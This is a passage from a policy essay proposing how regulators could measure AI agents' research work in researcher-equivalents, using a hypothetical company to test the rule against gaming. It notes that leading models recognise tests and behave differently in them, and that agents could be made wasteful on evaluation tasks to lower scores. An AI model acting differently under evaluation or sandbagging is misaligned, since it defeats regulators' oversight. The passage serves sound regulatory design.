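The basket could contain 200 tasks that researchers at several companies have done, spread across the categories in Epoch AI's list. Skilled researchers from outside those companies would do each task, and the typical time they took would be its value. The evaluators would match a sample of Brackwell's accepted work to the most similar tasks in the basket to estimate the work's value in human time.

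When work is valued by time, splitting it into pieces barely changes the total. A three-hour task divided into six half-hour tasks still counts as three hours. But an outsider spends part of each task getting to know the code, and if each piece took them 40 minutes as a result, the six would count as four hours. Evaluators should therefore value a whole job at once, even if the company logged it in parts.

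Outside researchers are a better benchmark for a law than the company's best engineer, who may leave. Using them also keeps the trigger the same across companies. But Chan and colleagues warn that human performance is hard to reproduce, which complicates comparisons over time. Evaluators could have each new group of researchers repeat a tenth of the old tasks, to correct for differences in speed between groups.

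#### Steering time

Brackwell's 500 workdays of steering come to 12 minutes per accepted task, which is optimistic. If staff spent 30 minutes on each success and 45 minutes on each failure, and agents succeeded at 46% of tasks, steering would take about 3,450 workdays each day, and the net figure would fall from 7,000 to about 4,050.

A company trying to stay below the trigger would therefore exaggerate its steering time. Chan and colleagues suggest automated time-tracking software, which would make this harder but raises concerns about employees' privacy. The number of employees also limits how much a company can exaggerate. If Brackwell had 2,000 researchers working ordinary days, it could not credibly claim 3,450 workdays.

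The rule also has to cover time that employees don't spend on any particular task. Wilmers and colleagues describe Anthropic's employees turning to "meta-work", such as monitoring groups of agents and building tools to see what their agents are doing. If Brackwell left this time out, its agents would appear to need less help than they do.

#### The estimate from computing

For the second estimate, evaluators run the company's agents on the basket, using the same model, software and settings as in ordinary work. They record how much computing the agents use, including on failed attempts, for each human workday of accepted results. Dividing the agents' total computing by this rate gives an estimate that doesn't rely on the company's record of what it accepted.

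Suppose Brackwell's research agents use 192,000 H100-hours a day, where an H100-hour is one H100 chip running for an hour. If they need 16 H100-hours to do one human workday of work on the basket, the estimate is 12,000 workdays, or 11,500 after subtracting 500 for steering. The estimate from accepted work is 7,000, so the range is 7,000 to 11,500. Brackwell would face an inspection but not the full obligations.

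The inspectors would first examine why Brackwell's accepted work took 25.6 H100-hours per human workday, 60% more than the basket did. Its real tasks may be messier than the basket's, or its staff may use agents wastefully. The company may also have recorded usable work as rejected to keep its total down.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a related disclosure, the share of internal inference compute that goes to internally deployed models. Companies could report it in arithmetic operations, chip-hours or tokens. That flexibility is harmless in a transparency report, but a threshold needs one unit, because a company that switched to a model half the size and generated the same amount of text would use about half the operations but the same number of tokens.

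#### The averaging period

Even if all 10,000 agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have raised the average number of agents running over a 30-day month by only about 1,200. A trigger based on the daily peak would count such a project the same as a permanent workforce, while one based on a yearly average could delay a warning by many months.

Charnock and colleagues suggest averaging over the month before publication, which seems a reasonable compromise. According to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, Anthropic measured how it divided its computing over a single week in July. A company allowed to choose the week could pick a quiet one, so the law should fix the dates and require the company to report its busiest day separately.

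How the law counts weekends could by itself decide whether Brackwell reaches the trigger. If its agents and their supervisors kept the same pace every day, they would produce 210,000 net workdays in a 30-day month, as much as 10,000 people who each work 21 days. The other figures here assume that the agents stop at weekends, but there is no reason for real agents to stop, so the law must specify which days to count.

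#### The count of agents

The published count would treat every instance with its own context as an agent, whether a person or another agent started it. Brackwell would report an average of 30,000 running agents and 6,000 active ones, along with the peak and the number of top-level agents. These figures would still help investigators after an incident. Because the count would have no legal consequence, the company would gain little by changing what it treats as a single agent.

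#### Who measures

The company has to supply the logs, because nobody else has them, but it shouldn't be the only one to interpret them. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, found that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Existing rules do little to standardise this evidence. According to Charnock and colleagues, California requires summaries of companies' risk assessments of internal use, and a European code of practice asks how companies use their models, but neither specifies what to disclose about internal deployments.

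Voluntary access has limits too, as the redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic showed. Pistillo and colleagues add that a planned check of the computing Anthropic devoted to safety was dropped partway through the assessment. A legal trigger can't depend on a check the company may withdraw from.

Under the draft rule, evaluators would choose which results to sample and report the full calculation to the regulator. The company could redact the public version but not the regulator's. If an AI model sorted or graded the work, the evaluators would repeat a random part of that sorting or grading with another developer's model and have people judge a smaller part.

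#### Keeping the unit up to date

Evaluators would have to remeasure the computing rate for each new model and each major change to the agents' software. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting benchmark results at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner, and the same schedule would work here. Evaluators would also replace a quarter of the basket every three months and keep many tasks secret, because Chan and colleagues warn that public tasks can leak into training data and that models can quickly reach top scores on a test.

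A new basket of tasks can change a company's score even if the company hasn't changed. Suppose Brackwell's agents score 8,000 on the old basket and 6,000 on a harder new one in the same month. The old trigger of 10,000 would then be equivalent to 7,500 on the new basket, and keeping it at 10,000 would relax the law. In practice, evaluators would calculate the adjustment from several companies, so that one company's unusual result didn't determine the trigger for everyone.

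OpenAI plans to change how it reports its progress as its measurement techniques improve. That is sensible for voluntary reports, but a regulator comparing results over time would need at least one period measured by both the old and new methods.

### Testing the rule

The table shows how Brackwell's results would change if it organised or labelled its work differently. The last two columns subtract steering time.

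| Change | Running agents | From accepted work | From computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30,000 | 7,000 | 11,500 |
| Splitting: each subagent passes its work to a new subagent and waits | 48,000 | 7,000 | 11,500 |
| Merging: Brackwell logs each parent and its subagents as one agent | 12,000 | 7,000 | 11,500 |
| Token inflation: agents use twice the computing for the same results | 30,000 | 7,000 | 11,500 |
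| Model shrinking: a new model does the same work with a quarter of the computing | 30,000 | 7,000 | 11,500 |
| Selective delegation: agents do 8,000 more easy three-hour tasks a day | about 30,000 | 10,000 | 11,900 |

Merging changes only the log, so it passes the test exactly. Splitting adds instructions and reports, which take a little extra computing. If the new arrangement made agents need much more computing, the evaluators would also see the increase on the basket, provided they used the same arrangement there.

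The results for token inflation and model shrinking depend on an up-to-date computing rate. With the old rate of 16 H100-hours per workday, token inflation would raise the computing-based estimate to 23,500, and model shrinking would lower it to 2,500. A company that wanted a low estimate could make its agents wasteful on the basket tasks but efficient at work. Evaluators can counter this by taking the settings from ordinary logs and mixing basket tasks into normal work. However, Chan and colleagues note that leading models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them.

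The rule only partly withstands selective delegation. The 8,000 easy tasks add 3,000 human workdays, enough to raise the estimate based on accepted work to the trigger. They hardly affect the estimate based on computing, assuming each workday of easy work takes only 2 H100-hours. Evaluators could infer from the narrower gap between the two estimates that the mix of work had changed, but not which estimate to believe.

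Requiring that someone use each result would exclude some of this work. A post on Redwood Research's blog argues that AI lets people generate a lot of very low-value code with little effort. Much of that code would still pass if "used" meant only that someone had added it to the company's codebase. A stricter test might require that an experiment, a training run or a research decision depended on the result.

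Useful work can still be worth less than the human time it would have taken. Brackwell may run 8,000 extra checks a day because each costs almost nothing. If it had to pay researchers to do them, it might have run only 500. Counting all 8,000 at the time a human would have needed overstates what the agents contribute, but counting only 500 ignores the benefit of the rest. Statistical offices have a similar difficulty when the price of a product falls sharply and people buy much more of it. A reasonable compromise is to publish the total for each kind of task, so that readers can see whether 7,000 researcher-equivalents consist mostly of monitoring.

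A company could also relabel the research itself. If Brackwell moved a third of its accepted tasks to a department called product engineering, its net figure would fall from 7,000 to about 4,500, assuming the steering time stayed the same. Or it could divide the agents between two subsidiaries, each well below the trigger. The law would therefore have to define research by task, using a published list, and add up the work of companies under common control.

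### The cost, and the case for a cruder trigger

Timing the basket would be feasible. If 200 tasks took a day each and three people did every task, the first basket would take 600 workdays. Replacing a quarter of the tasks each quarter would take another 600 workdays a year, and reviewing 1,000 results a month at half an hour each would take 750. After the first basket, the work would take about 1,350 workdays a year, or five to six full-time researchers. With 1,000 results, the estimated acceptance rate would have a margin of error of about three percentage points.

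People would be harder to find than money, because the work needs researchers who can judge leading companies' experiments but don't work for those companies. Longer tasks make this worse. Timing 50 week-long tasks with three people each would take another 750 workdays, and the basket would probably need more of these tasks as agents improve.

Disclosure also has drawbacks. Charnock and colleagues warn that figures on computing could reveal a company's strategy, including a new training run well before the model's release. News that one company had shifted heavily towards internal use could also push its competitors to do the same. They suggest publishing only high-level summaries and giving the details to regulators or to outside parties under confidentiality agreements.

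The best argument against the draft rule is that it may be too slow. OpenAI's ratio of agent time to human time rose by 84% in about three months. If Brackwell's accepted work grew at that rate, it would rise from 7,000 to 10,000 in less than two months and to about 12,900 in three. Accepted work may grow more slowly than agent time, but a careful measurement could still be out of date before the evaluators finished it.

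A complicated rule also gives a company more to contest. Brackwell's lawyers could challenge the choice of tasks, the people who timed them and the definition of steering, while the company kept adding agents. A limit on computing would be harder to contest, because the company already meters its chips and an inspector could check the total within days.

How precise the measurement needs to be depends on what happens when a company reaches the threshold. If the only result is an inspection, a false alarm might take about as much work as METR's assessment of Anthropic, or roughly 140 workdays. A law that stopped a company's next training run would need much better evidence.

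A government could therefore use a simple computing threshold to decide which companies have to make the full measurement. At Brackwell's rate of 16 H100-hours per workday, 5,000 researcher-equivalents use 80,000 H100-hours a day. A threshold at that level would start the measurement at about half the legal trigger and leave some time to complete it. But it would need an expiry date, because the computing needed for each researcher-equivalent may fall. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year. If that rate held for research, which it may not, and came entirely from using less computing, the same 80,000 H100-hours could supply 65,000 researcher-equivalents a year later.
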